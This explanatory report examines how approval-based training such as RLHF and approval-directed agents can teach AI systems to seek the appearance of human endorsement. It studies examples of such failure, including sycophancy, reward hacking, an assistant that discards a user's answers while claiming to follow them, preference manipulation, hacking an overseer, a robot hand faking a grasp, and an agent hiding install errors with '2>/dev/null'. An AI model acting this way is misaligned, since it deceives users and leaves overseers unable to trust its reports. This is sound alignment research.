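# Learning values from a model of human approval, and the risk that an AI pursues only the appearance of endorsement

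## Approval, endorsement and having a say

Learning from human approval is a family of methods for giving an artificial intelligence (AI) system human values. Because nobody has managed to write those values as a rule a computer could follow, developers collect people's judgements of what a system does, train a second model to predict such judgements, and adjust the system until its behaviour scores well on the predictions. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which companies use to train chat assistants. They now also use other material, such as synthetic text generated from written principles, but human feedback remains central, as *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) notes. Some designs rely on approval even more. The researcher Paul Christiano proposed an approval-directed agent, which would choose every action by the approval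 it expects.

All of these methods could teach a system to produce the signs of approval (a high rating, a satisfied user, a person who feels consulted) even when the person would object if they saw and understood what it had done.

### What a rating leaves out

Suppose Marta asks an AI assistant to plan a week's holiday. It asks her five questions and learns that she wants mountains, no flights and a small budget. The assistant could build the itinerary from her answers. Those wishes are hard to combine, so the plan would include a nine-hour train journey and a plain guesthouse, and she would rate it 7 out of 10. Or the assistant could discard her answers and return the same popular tour of alpine lakes it gives everybody, under the heading "Your trip, based on what you told us". She would rate that 8, because it reads well and is close enough to what she had in mind. A system that maximises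 predicted ratings would choose the stock tour, and its prediction that she would rate it 8 would be correct.

That 8 is her recorded approval, which is the rating, click or choice that a person gives and the system stores. Her considered approval is the rating she would give if she knew the relevant facts and had time to think. If she learned that the assistant had thrown her answers away, she might lower her rating to a 3.

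Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI risk, drew much the same distinction in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). In his example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would not really help him, since he would have chosen B if he had known where the diamond was. Yudkowsky grades such guesses about what a person would want by distance. The distance is short if the person would readily agree once someone explained the matter, and long if their present self would find the conclusion incomprehensible. Considered approval belongs at the short end, but it is still hypothetical, and Yudkowsky notes that it can't be observed directly. Researchers can only approximate it, for instance by giving some judges more time or more facts than others and comparing their ratings.

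Endorsement is stricter than considered approval, because it must also rest on the person's own values and the AI must not have produced it by steering the person. Suppose the assistant had spent months talking Marta out of her liking for quiet places and into a taste for large resorts, which are easier to book. She could then learn every fact about a resort, think it over for a week and still rate it 9, but her approval would not count as endorsement.

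Sharma and colleagues distinguish three ways an assistant can do this kind of damage, using the example of someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. The assistant might convince them that the forest is degraded scrubland, which gives them a false belief. It might leave their beliefs accurate but press them into ranking economic need above protection, a judgement that is not authentically theirs. Or it might draft a public comment for them that misstates their position. More information would correct the false belief but not the inauthentic judgement, so considered approval cannot stand in for endorsement. It is harder to distinguish ordinary persuasion from manipulation, which is influence that bypasses a person's judgement. People disagree about where that boundary lies, and because the definition of endorsement depends on it, that definition is disputed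 too.

Marta's 8 also reflects a sense that the assistant consulted her. Felt say is a person's sense of having influenced a decision. A person has actual say if the outcome would have been different had they wanted something else. A questionnaire can measure only felt say, but actual say can be tested, and the test is easy to run on software. If we change "mountains" to "coast" in Marta's answers and run the assistant again with everything else the same, the honest version returns a different trip and the other version returns the same alpine lakes. Even if the stock tour happens to be exactly what she wanted, she had no say in it. An assistant that silently picked up her tastes from earlier trips might give her a good deal of actual say without her noticing.

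### How a system learns approval

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) propose first learning from a user's feedback what to achieve, then training an agent to achieve it. Users only have to recognise a good result, so they can train a system to do things they could not do themselves. Leike and colleagues explicitly assume that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They acknowledge exceptions such as yes-or-no questions, whose answers can be as hard to check as to find, though they expect checking to be easier than finding the answer once the user also demands an explanation.

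To start training, the developer has a language model write two responses to a prompt and shows both to a person, who picks the better one. The system stores the choice. Papers call this person an annotator, evaluator, overseer or user, and this report uses "judge" for all of them.

The next step turns many such choices into a single scale. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out the standard mathematics, which uses a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assigns each response a number r, its reward, and links the numbers to choices by the formula

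P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal rewards, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. If one response's reward is higher by 1, its chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, its chance is 88%. The formula uses only the difference between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward doesn't change the probabilities.

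A reward model, also called a preference model, is a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and returns r. Training adjusts the network to make the stored choices as probable as possible under the formula. If 73 of every 100 judges prefer the stock tour to the honest itinerary, the trained network scores the stock tour about 1 point higher. In practice, the network is useful because it can score responses that no human has rated. But it reduces every cause of a choice to one number. Accuracy, polish, flattery and the pleasant sense of having been consulted all raise r in the same way, to the extent that they influenced the judges.

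The last step trains the policy, the rule by which the AI chooses its outputs. In a chat assistant the policy is the language model itself. Training looks for the policy that maximises

average reward − (1/β) × KL(policy ‖ starting model).

The second term is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved from that of the model it started as. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the judges' choices are a reasonable guide. A larger β weakens the penalty, so training pushes harder towards high reward.

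This problem has an exact solution for an idealised policy that can assign any probabilities to its responses. The new probability of each response is its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the assistant began by producing the honest itinerary 80% of the time and the stock tour 20% of the time, and the stock tour's reward is 1 point higher. The stock tour's share rises to 40% at β = 1 and 83% at β = 3. At β = 5 it reaches 97%, even though judges preferred the stock tour by only 73 to 27.

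Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this. Training makes any behaviour that can be flagged in a response more common exactly when the behaviour correlates positively with e^(βr) among the starting model's own responses. For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the size of the change also depends on p(1 − p), where p is the share of the starting model's responses that showed it, so a behaviour that was almost never present will hardly change in frequency. Optimisation can therefore amplify a bias, but the bias itself has to come from the reward, and ultimately from the people who made the choices.

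Their analysis also shows that, because the weights are exponential, a few rare responses with extremely high rewards can dominate the result as β grows. A reward model may therefore favour honest responses on average and still drive the policy towards dishonest ones when β is large enough. The same effect can occur without changing the model, if a developer draws N responses and returns the one with the highest reward (best-of-N). If the stock tour always scores highest, an assistant that writes it 20% of the time will return it 59% of the time with four draws and 89% with ten.

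### Where the four failures enter

Recorded approval can diverge from endorsement even before anyone makes a judgment, because judges compare only what a screen shows them, and the reward model learns from that display. Suppose the assistant buys Marta's train tickets through a reseller that keeps her passport details, and the summary she rates leaves this out. A more careful purchase would have produced the same summary and received the same score. Marta cannot tell the difference from the summary, however patient or skilled she is. The assumption that judging is easier than doing offers little protection here, because it concerns judging outcomes, and she has only a report of one.

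A judge who has all the relevant information can still choose wrongly. The itinerary may describe a six-hour bus transfer as a scenic drive, and Marta, who has the timetable, skims it and approves. The description misled her about information she already had, and unlike in the passport case, an hour with a map would have corrected her mistake. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive her. If such descriptions win comparisons, fitting the reward model to those comparisons raises their reward, and training makes them more common. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well on the training signal in a way its designers did not intend. A familiar form in chat assistants is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a person when accuracy or good judgement calls for something else.

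In the Bradley–Terry formula, the rewards r(a) and r(b) are fixed before the comparison, and the judge's choice only reveals them. This is a reasonably good description of a paid annotator who reads two texts and moves on. It is a much worse description of a daily user whose ratings feed the next round of training, because the assistant can then raise its score by changing what she wants. In the resort example, Marta's recorded approval and her considered approval are both high. Giving her more facts or more time will not expose the problem, since she would be judging by the altered wants. Sharma and colleagues make the related point that most preference datasets capture what people want in the short term, so a policy can fit them closely and still serve a person's long-term interests badly.

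The stock tour illustrates the remaining failure, in which the judge feels they have a say but has none. A stored comparison contains only two outputs and a choice, so it omits the itinerary Marta would have received had she answered differently. Only that itinerary could show whether she was really consulted. A reward model may detect a gross mismatch between her answers and the plan, but when the two match, it cannot determine whether her answers influenced the plan. It can easily learn, however, that the words "based on what you told us" raise ratings. As with the bus, Marta holds a false belief, but this one is about how the decision was made. The tour may be excellent, and she could endorse it and still object to having had no part in choosing it.

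### The argument about smiling faces

People argued over this danger well before RLHF existed. Bill Hibbard made an early proposal in *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column for the magazine *Computer Graphics* (Hibbard, 2001). He rejected fixed laws like those Isaac Asimov wrote for his fictional robots. He argued that laws are always ambiguous and that a very intelligent machine could search them for loopholes. He wanted machines to have love for all humans as their basic emotion. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the result into more complex machines as their source of reward. Those machines would also learn to predict future happiness and treat the predictions as values.

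Hibbard's earlier design is quite similar to RLHF, but uses a recogniser of expressions instead of a reward model. He saw some of the risks, and warned against reducing values to a single number such as average happiness, because a machine could raise the average by letting unhappy people die.

Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might produce the expressions alone. He wrote in an email that a euphoric drug would satisfy the goal, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The system would seem to work until it had the physical means to make them. In May 2003, Hibbard (2003) replied in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* that intelligence consists in modelling the long-term effects of behaviour. He argued that an intelligent mind would come to connect happiness with family life, food, freedom and friends, much as a baby's simple responses to warmth and milk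 grow into a rich attachment to its mother. He wrote that his own reward was the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, and that this had never led him to think of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

The objection became well known in the form Yudkowsky (2008) later gave it in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He quoted the 2001 column and asked whether a superintelligence built that way would tile the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces. Drafts of the chapter had circulated in 2006, and Hibbard (2006) argued in *Reply to AIRisk* that the scenario was contradictory because it assumed an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a smiley from a human face.

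They continued by email that June (*Re: Two draft papers*). Yudkowsky (2006) granted that a superintelligence could tell a human smile from a molecular smiley. He argued that telling two things apart uses only information in the things themselves, but sorting them into "counts as a smile" and "does not count" depends on a boundary that someone has to supply. Training examples supply it only in part, because many different boundaries fit the same examples. *Magical Categories* (Yudkowsky, 2008) calculates that there are 2^65,536 possible black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels, and 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort them into positive and negative. Yudkowsky (2006) had also pointed out that more training would not settle the matter, because a young AI cannot make molecular smileys, so nobody gets to mark one as wrong.

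By then, Hibbard had replaced the hard-wired recogniser in his design. The version he published in 2004 used one that keeps learning, with agreement from humans as its reward (Hibbard 2006). Yudkowsky thought the same problem remained, since tiny speakers playing "Yes! Good job!" could replace human agreement just as smileys had replaced smiles. Hibbard (2006) answered that people constantly rely on a shared sense of what words cover. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent mind that earned its reward by agreeing with people would learn that shared sense, and that hardly anyone thinks a molecular smiley is a human.

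Later progress supports Hibbard on recognition, since current language models can easily tell a drawn smiley from a happy person. But the two disagreed about whether a machine's knowledge governs its reward, and in the 2001 design it does not. The builders first train the recogniser on simple machines and then freeze it, so a later, cleverer machine could know that a smiley is not a person and still be rewarded for making one. The 2004 revision is better because the recogniser improves along with the machine, but it still gives the machine a reason to obtain the agreement by whatever means are easiest.

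*Magical Categories* also argues that Hibbard's proposal would fail even if he conveyed exactly the right concept of a human smile. Yudkowsky wrote that the AI would behave well while pleasing its programmers was its only way to produce smiles, but that once it had the power, it would wire real faces into permanent smiles.

Hibbard eventually reached a similar conclusion in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012). He still thought the smiley-face claim was mistaken, but now called it moot because he had found what he regarded as the true error in his idea. By 2008 he wanted the AI to recognise and promote "long-term life satisfaction" instead of happy expressions. In 2012 he wrote that the AI would maximise its reward by modifying humans so that it could satisfy them more easily. In that scenario the recogniser works and the people are real, but they are satisfied because the AI has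 changed what it takes to satisfy them.

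## The approval-directed agent

In *Approval directed agents* (2014), Paul Christiano proposed an agent called Arthur with a human judge called Hugh. Whenever Arthur has to act, it estimates the rating Hugh would give each possible action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arthur does not aim at a future, unlike the machine in Hibbard's 2012 correction, which would alter people because it aims at a future in which they are satisfied.

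Given a good enough question-answering system, Arthur could work by asking it how good Hugh would judge each action to be, on a scale from 0 to 1, if Hugh understood the situation and had a few hours to decide.

The target is therefore Hugh's considered approval, and Hugh seldom has to rate anything in person. He can oversee many Arthurs at once and still have free time. Christiano deliberately limited the imagined reflection to a few hours at Hugh's own desk, which probably would not change Hugh's priorities. Much longer reflection might, for instance by convincing him that he lives in a simulation.

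### What Arthur gains and gives up

Christiano concedes that, under this design, the weaker of Arthur and Hugh limits every decision, because Arthur does something only if it looks good to both of them. In chess, for example, Arthur ought to play the strongest move, but it will play the move that Hugh would think strongest.

He saw several ways to make Hugh stronger. The imagined Hugh can have powerful computers, many assistants and the benefit of hindsight. Hugh can also rate choices smaller than moves, such as which lines of play Arthur should explore next. If Arthur makes billions of these choices, and Hugh would think hard about each one, the whole system could play much better than Hugh. Each Arthur can also help to oversee its successor, by advising Hugh or doing the rating itself. Developers could start with a simple agent and a simple judge, without first having to evaluate the whole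 future of the universe. They could then strengthen both together, provided that each judge approves of the next step and can recognise an improvement.

Christiano also liked that the design leaves so much open to change. A machine with a fixed goal may never correct a mistake in that goal, and its builders can also make subtler errors, such as giving it a bad theory of decision-making. Arthur can change its reasoning, and even its overseer, whenever Hugh would approve of the change. One reader of the proposal saw a danger in this, because a manipulator would need to persuade Hugh only once, about who should replace him.

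His other main argument is that approval-direction seems to fail gracefully. If Hugh were apathetic and rated actions superficially, Arthur would do sloppy work, and somebody would soon notice. An agent with a badly specified goal has a reason to hide the fault, since its users would otherwise correct it. Christiano thought Arthur would have no such reason unless Hugh deliberately approved of concealment. That condition seems too narrow, because Hugh could also reward concealment without intending to, as Marta did when she approved the "scenic drive".

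Christiano recognized that Hugh, the human overseer, might rate an action highly because he misunderstands it, and that an agent searching hard for high ratings could find such actions and take them. His answer was to apply the approval rule to the internal calculations of Arthur, the agent, as well. Arthur would perform a calculation because Hugh would approve of performing it, and Hugh would presumably disapprove of a search for his own blind spots. The rule can't govern every step, because working out what Hugh thinks already involves moving data around a computer, and at that level Arthur follows its program. But Hugh could approve of the program, or of the rule of thumb that led to it.

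Christiano thought the most important open question was probably whether anyone could build an intelligent agent this way without it becoming goal-directed. He saw particular trouble if developers searched through many possible agents and kept those that behaved well on tests. They would have little control over how the chosen agent worked internally, and an agent that earned high ratings in the tests might not continue to seek approval elsewhere. In 2014 he thought such a search was unlikely. In notes he later added to the post, he said that the method could probably cope with it, and that he now had in mind systems trained almost entirely by gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting neural networks. Training Arthur this way would be close to the case Christiano was originally less comfortable with, in which Arthur learns what "approval" means from examples of Hugh's ratings.

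### The bridge that may collapse

The rule does not specify how Hugh should turn his opinion into a number, and an obvious choice can go badly wrong. In Christiano's example, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. Arthur also believes that Hugh knows for certain whether the bridge will hold. Suppose Hugh always rates the best action 1 and every other action 0. Crossing is best unless the bridge would collapse, so Arthur drives across because crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, compared with 0.01 for staying off.

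On Hugh's scale, a needless delay and a fatal fall both score 0, so Arthur has no reason to treat them differently, even though Hugh has perfect knowledge here and doesn't want Arthur to end up in the river.

Christiano suggested two remedies. Hugh can judge Arthur by what it knew at the time, and give a high rating for crossing only if Arthur knew the bridge was safe. Or he can make his ratings reflect the stakes. If a safe crossing earns 1, a collapse earns 0 and waiting earns 0.999, then crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur waits. Christiano thought Hugh should probably do both, which is easier if Hugh understands what Arthur is thinking. In high-stakes settings, he also wanted Hugh to make Arthur consult him occasionally even when Arthur had predicted his wishes correctly, so that Arthur would still ask when its prediction was wrong.

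The comparisons used in RLHF have much the same weakness as Hugh's first scale. If judges compare "cross" with "wait" after they know whether the bridge held, crossing wins 99 times out of 100, and a reward model fitted to those choices will score crossing about 4.6 points higher than waiting. The choices don't show that the hundredth case was a disaster. Giving judges more facts does not help by itself, because in hindsight, a reckless crossing that succeeded looks like a good decision.

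### Reward, inferred wants and approval

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, compared approval-directed agents with two other designs in *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018).

A standard reinforcement learner predicts the reward it will receive and acts to maximise it. If it could take control of whatever issues the reward, it would get more reward that way than by doing its intended task. This is called wireheading, and Demski calls this form of it the easy problem because a change in design removes the incentive. An "observation-utility" agent uses its current utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome, to evaluate the futures its plans would lead to. It could rewrite the function to give every outcome the highest value, but it has no reason to, because the current function gives that future a low score.

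The agent can also be uncertain about the right utility function, which is why Demski puts assistance games in the same group. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) describe an assistance game as a two-player game in which a person and an assistant share a reward function that only the person knows at the start. The assistant has to infer it from what the person does. An early version was cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) gives the principles behind CIRL: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

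Supporters argue that this uncertainty would make a machine defer to people. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, give the argument in mathematical form. A robot is considering an action that has some value U to a person, but it does not know U. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off. A rational person lets the action go ahead only if U is positive. The expected values are then

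- acting at once: E[U]
- switching itself off: 0
- waiting: E[max(U, 0)]

Waiting is never worse than the alternatives. If the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that U is 10 and a 40% chance that it is −10, acting at once is worth 2 on average and waiting is worth 6, because the person will block the action if U is −10. As the robot becomes more certain, the advantage of waiting shrinks towards zero.

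People also make mistakes, which makes waiting less valuable. Suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 6 − 10e, so the robot does better to act at once if e is above 40%. If the robot is 95% sure that the action is good, it stops waiting once e passes 5%. With equal stakes, the robot defers only while it expects the person to be wrong less often than it would be. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot is sometimes right not to defer. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. The argument is much less reassuring if the machine is overconfident, because it could then treat a competent adult the same way.

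Even a perfectly rational person may not get the machine to wait if each sees only part of the situation. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), an assistant has some code that should delete a user's files. Only the user knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. The four combinations are equally likely, and the values of running the code are as follows.

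| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer on version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer on version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Leaving the code alone is worth 0. If the assistant always asks first, a user on version 1.0 should refuse, since running the code would be worth −1 on average, and a user on version 2.0 should agree, since it would be worth +2. The overall average is then 1. The user and assistant can raise this average to 1.75 if the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. So an assistant whose goals exactly match the user's will sometimes act without asking her.

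If the assistant could tell the human everything it had observed, she could safely make every decision herself. But Garber and colleagues also prove that in some games, giving the human more information, or letting the two communicate a limited amount, makes the assistant defer less.

Researchers have made progress on making assistance games practical. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft, where it had to infer the intended house from more than 10^400 possibilities. They tested it with a simulated person on houses it had not seen in training. The assistant cut the number of building actions the person took from 200 to 158 and raised the completed share of the house from about 71% to 80%. Real players in a study rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac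 (2026) write that exact solutions are still intractable in general, but they identify a class of games in which a person can reveal the goal in a single step by choosing an action that the assistant interprets as a hint.

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive, because the assistant's performance depends on the person's true goal and not on their feedback. In Minecraft, the researchers had the plan of each house and could calculate the true score during training. Nobody has an equivalent plan of what Marta wants from her holidays, so an assistant would have to rely on a model of how her behaviour reflects her wants. If that model is wrong, the assistant could serve her badly while following the theory exactly. *The Specification Trap* (2025) raises the more basic objection that the assistant is uncertain about which utility function a person has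 but assumes that they have one. In Laidlaw and colleagues' version, the person's goal also stays fixed throughout the game, so the mathematics cannot describe an assistant that talks Marta into liking resorts. A later section covers formal work that drops the assumption of a fixed goal and models preferences that an AI can change.

### Asking the person as they are now

Demski worries that the second design requires somebody to define "how much the human likes the plan", and that the machine can usually manipulate whatever they write down. He calls this the hard problem of wireheading. Protecting the utility function from tampering does not solve it, because the function refers to a person and the machine can tamper with the person. Hibbard later came to believe that he had made this kind of error in 2001.

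Approval-directed agents seem to solve the problem of manipulation by using the person's judgment of a plan before the plan can affect her. Suppose Marta's assistant could book the guesthouse, which she would afterwards rate 7, or spend six months warming her to large resorts and then book one, which she would rate 9. An assistant that maximises her eventual satisfaction chooses the resort. An approval-directed assistant predicts how Marta would rate the six-month campaign today, before it has influenced her. If she understood it, she might give it a 1. The solution to the easy problem is similar, except that the agent evaluates plans with its current utility function instead of Marta's current judgment.

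The agent also rates actions one at a time and does not plan for high ratings later, so it has no motive to begin such a campaign, though it could still drift into one. Marta might approve of a link to a hotel with a nice pool, then of another, and end up with tastes she would have objected to at the start, without ever rating the series as a whole.

Some of the protection depends on how Hugh's ratings reach Arthur. In the version where Arthur learns from examples, Hugh can enter ratings after the event, including ratings for actions Arthur did not take, and Arthur tries to predict them. A reader asked why Arthur would not show Hugh an argument that would unhinge him and make him enter the highest rating. Christiano replied by distinguishing the ratings Hugh would give as he is from those he would give once hacked. Suppose Hugh as he is would rate doing nothing 0.7 and the hack 0, while a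 hacked Hugh would rate them 0 and 1. A reward maximiser would get 0.7 for leaving Hugh alone and 1 for hacking him, so it hacks him.

Arthur instead estimates the probability p that it will hack Hugh, then averages the ratings that the hacked and unhacked Hugh would give each action, weighted by p and 1 − p. Doing nothing scores 0.7 × (1 − p) and hacking scores p, so hacking scores higher only if p is above about 0.41. Arthur's expectation is therefore self-fulfilling, because expecting to hack Hugh gives it a reason to do so, and expecting not to gives it a reason to leave him alone.

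Christiano acknowledged that such a belief could be self-fulfilling, and he trusted other safeguards more. Developers could keep each action too small to contain a whole attack and define approval as the rating Hugh would give if the action did not happen. Decoupled approval and MONA, two training methods described in a later section, develop related ideas.

### Training a stand-in for Hugh

The real Hugh could not evaluate Arthur's plans fast enough. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI at the research organisation Astera, notes that a person going about their day considers several plans a second, or millions a year. A useful AI would probably need billions or trillions of evaluations. A model trained on a sample of Hugh's judgements would have to replace him, and it would have the same gaps in knowledge. If Arthur were inventing a new technology and had an idea that Hugh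 could not follow, a faithful imitation of Hugh could not evaluate the idea either.

It is also hard to know what such a model has learned. Demski asks how we could trust it, and a general argument about goals in the same post shows why this is difficult. Suppose developers want a machine to learn what it means to build a bridge, so they train a classifier on camera images of people building bridges and doing other things. The machine could satisfy the classifier by playing a video of bridge-building in front of its own camera. A better design first learns a model of the physical world, then learns which states of that model count as building a bridge. Playing the video would no longer work, because the machine's model of the world would contain a screen and no bridge.

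But people labelled the training examples, and their labelling is also part of the physical world. The machine may therefore learn that building a bridge means "what humans label as building bridges", which will fit the training data at least as well as the concept the developers intended. Negative examples ruled out some earlier misunderstandings, but they cannot rule out this one, because anything the developers label as "not a bridge" is also something that humans did not label as a bridge.

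The same argument applies to approval. Suppose Hugh has rated 10,000 actions and got 200 of them wrong, because he was tired or because the description left something out. A model that had learned what Hugh would approve of on full consideration would fail to match 200 of the stored ratings. A model that had learned only to predict the stored ratings could match all 10,000, and training rewards a closer match. If Hugh had made no mistakes, both models would fit the ratings perfectly. Yudkowsky argued in *Magical Categories* that many different boundaries fit the same examples. Here one wrong boundary is sure to be among the best fits, and an agent guided by it would have a reason to care about the record of Hugh's approval instead of what he thinks.

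Demski tentatively suggested having people judge the machine's hypotheses as well as its behaviour. They could classify made-up cases, including bridges in imaginary worlds where nobody labels anything. A bridge in such a world is still a bridge, so these cases would distinguish being a bridge from being labelled as one. For this to work, somebody would have to explain the contents of the machine's learned model in terms people can understand, a problem Demski called "its own pandora's box".

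Training may not produce the wrong idea even if that idea fits well, and researchers disagree about how likely it is to do so. One critic of Demski's argument thought that a system might acquire decent values before it knew anything about its own training. Those values would already be earning high rewards, so learning later where the rewards came from would create little pressure to change them. Demski tentatively disagreed. He suspected that a neural network contains all the competing ideas from the beginning, which would make the order of the evidence matter much less. He also argued that no feedback could count against a system for accurately modelling the source of its feedback. He seems right about the feedback, but that doesn't settle the critic's question, because training can arrive at an idea that isn't the best fit.

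### Pride in one's own honesty

In March 2026, Byrnes defended approval-directed agents with an example from human psychology. He had never believed in iterated distillation and amplification, the training scheme Christiano later built around the idea, but he thought the idea itself might be worth saving.

Byrnes gives the example of Alex, who greatly admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex would love Hugh's approval and might be able to get it by tricking Hugh into thinking him honest. But when Alex considers the trick, he imagines what Hugh would think of it and is put off, even though the real Hugh might never find out. The imagined Hugh judges the plan in advance, much as the present-day human judges plans in Christiano's design. Byrnes traces this to an innate drive he calls Approval Reward, which makes it pleasant to think that people we admire think well of us. Over time, he argues,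 this drive produces pride in being an honest person.

If Byrnes is right about Alex, a generally intelligent mind can use the approval-directed trick, at least some of the time. That would be better evidence than a design on paper, but it is not a guarantee, and Byrnes says other motives may outweigh Alex's pride.

A reader asked in the comments what would keep the imagined approval accurate. People can model themselves on someone long dead or on a fictional character, and if the approval they imagine drifts away from what is actually good, no feedback will correct it. Byrnes replied that he wanted to understand how the brain produces such motives, not to offer a plan, much as the Wright brothers learned from soaring birds without building a plane that looked like one. He added that some people act on their self-image even when they are confident that nobody will ever know, or that those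 they care about most will despise them for it. This is a good response to doubts about whether the motive exists, but it doesn't answer the reader's question, since a motive that persists without other people's approval will also persist when nobody corrects it.

Byrnes had already been cautious about using the drive in machines. In a comment on *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), he wrote of "strong concerns that Approval Reward won't work on AGI" (artificial general intelligence), though he had no proof that it would fail. He returned to the need for feedback in July 2026, in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, through a debate between an optimist and a pessimist. The pessimist says that people go off the rails when they have no social contact or unchecked power over others, so pride must need an occasional real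 experience of approval or of getting caught. The optimist says that Lee Kuan Yew stayed fairly sane and humble despite having plenty of power for 30 years, and suggests that engineers could perhaps find whatever makes people need these experiences and adjust it in a machine. Byrnes himself concludes that such a motive can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only in certain setups.

Byrnes no longer favours the setup in the story of Alex, where the virtue comes from an admired person. Developers could choose whose approval the AI cares about, but would have little control over how it sought that approval. Whenever Hugh approves of the AI, he will express approval, but the AI will have shown honesty and integrity on only some of those occasions. Byrnes thinks the AI would therefore learn to come across well to Hugh, and would lie and cheat to do it. This is very close to Demski's argument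 about labels. Byrnes adds that "coming across as honest" is probably easier to learn than honesty, because Hugh's immediate reaction depends on the impression the AI makes.

In the July notes, Byrnes favours what he calls a "desire-first" route. Someone who loves wine may come to admire other wine enthusiasts and then to take pride in being one. Similarly, an AI with a built-in dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding might come to take pride in finding and sharing the truth. Byrnes admits this sounds convoluted, and his pessimist calls it a "Rube Goldberg plan". He would still give the AI some desire for the approval of real people, because he thinks it encourages respect for what they want, even though it also encourages flattery. He does not yet know how to balance the two.

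## The agent that hides its error messages

Byrnes worries that an AI trained on approval will learn to come across well to whoever judges it. In 2017, a simulated robot hand learned to do this without any social motives. Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind were testing an early form of RLHF, described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, in which judges compared short clips of an agent's behaviour instead of written responses. The method worked on Atari games and simulated walking robots. But the robot hand, which was supposed to grasp an object, moved between the object and the camera so that it "only appeared to be grasping it", according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*.

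From the camera's angle, a hand in front of the object looks almost the same as a hand around it. The judges preferred clips that appeared to show a grasp, so the agent learned to put its hand in front of the object without gripping it.

One advantage of the method, according to DeepMind (2017), is that a human could spot and correct undesired behaviour during training while reviewing only about 0.1% of what the agent did. But the human can correct only behaviour they can see. OpenAI found this problem and fixed it by adding thick white lines to the scene as a visual cue. A fix is harder to find when an agent works inside a computer system and the judge gets a log file thousands of lines long.

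### What a silent log is worth

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what RLHF teaches an agent when the judge sees only part of what happened, a condition they call partial observability. They point out that ChatGPT users were already in this position. The model read web pages the user never saw, and the user clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on the answer. OpenAI's privacy policy allowed the company to train on those clicks.

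In the main example, an agent has to install Nvidia's graphics drivers on a computer and then CUDA, the software that lets programs run calculations on Nvidia's chips. The judge sees only the log. If the CUDA installation fails, an error message appears in the log, unless the agent has added "2>/dev/null" to its command, which discards error messages. The true return is the total reward for what actually happened, according to the judge's values.

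| What happened | What the log shows | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers installed, CUDA not attempted | Drivers installed | 1 |
| Drivers and CUDA installed | Both installed | 11 |
| Drivers installed, CUDA failed, error shown | Drivers installed, CUDA error | −4 |
| Drivers installed, CUDA failed, error hidden | Drivers installed | −4 − r |

The number r is how much worse a failure is for the judge when the agent hides it. Two of the four outcomes produce the same log, so the judge has to guess between them. Lang and colleagues represent the guess as a belief B(s′ | o), the probability the judge gives to each sequence of events s′ after seeing the log o. The judge then values the log at the average return of the sequences that might lie behind it:

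believed return of s = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′)

G is the true return, O(s) is the log that the sequence s produces, and the sum runs over every possible s′. The judge picks between logs by the Bradley–Terry formula, with believed returns in place of true ones. Ordinary RLHF treats those choices as judgements of what happened, so even with unlimited comparisons it learns the believed return and trains the agent to maximise that.

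Suppose the log mentions only the drivers, and the judge thinks there is a probability h that the agent hid a failed CUDA installation. The believed return is

(1 − h) × 1 + h × (−4 − r) = 1 − h(5 + r).

A failure with a visible error message has a believed return of −4. Hiding the failure therefore has a higher believed return whenever 1 − h(5 + r) > −4, or equivalently h < 5/(5 + r). The chance that CUDA installs successfully doesn't affect this condition, because a successful installation produces the same log and the same return whether or not the agent was suppressing errors.

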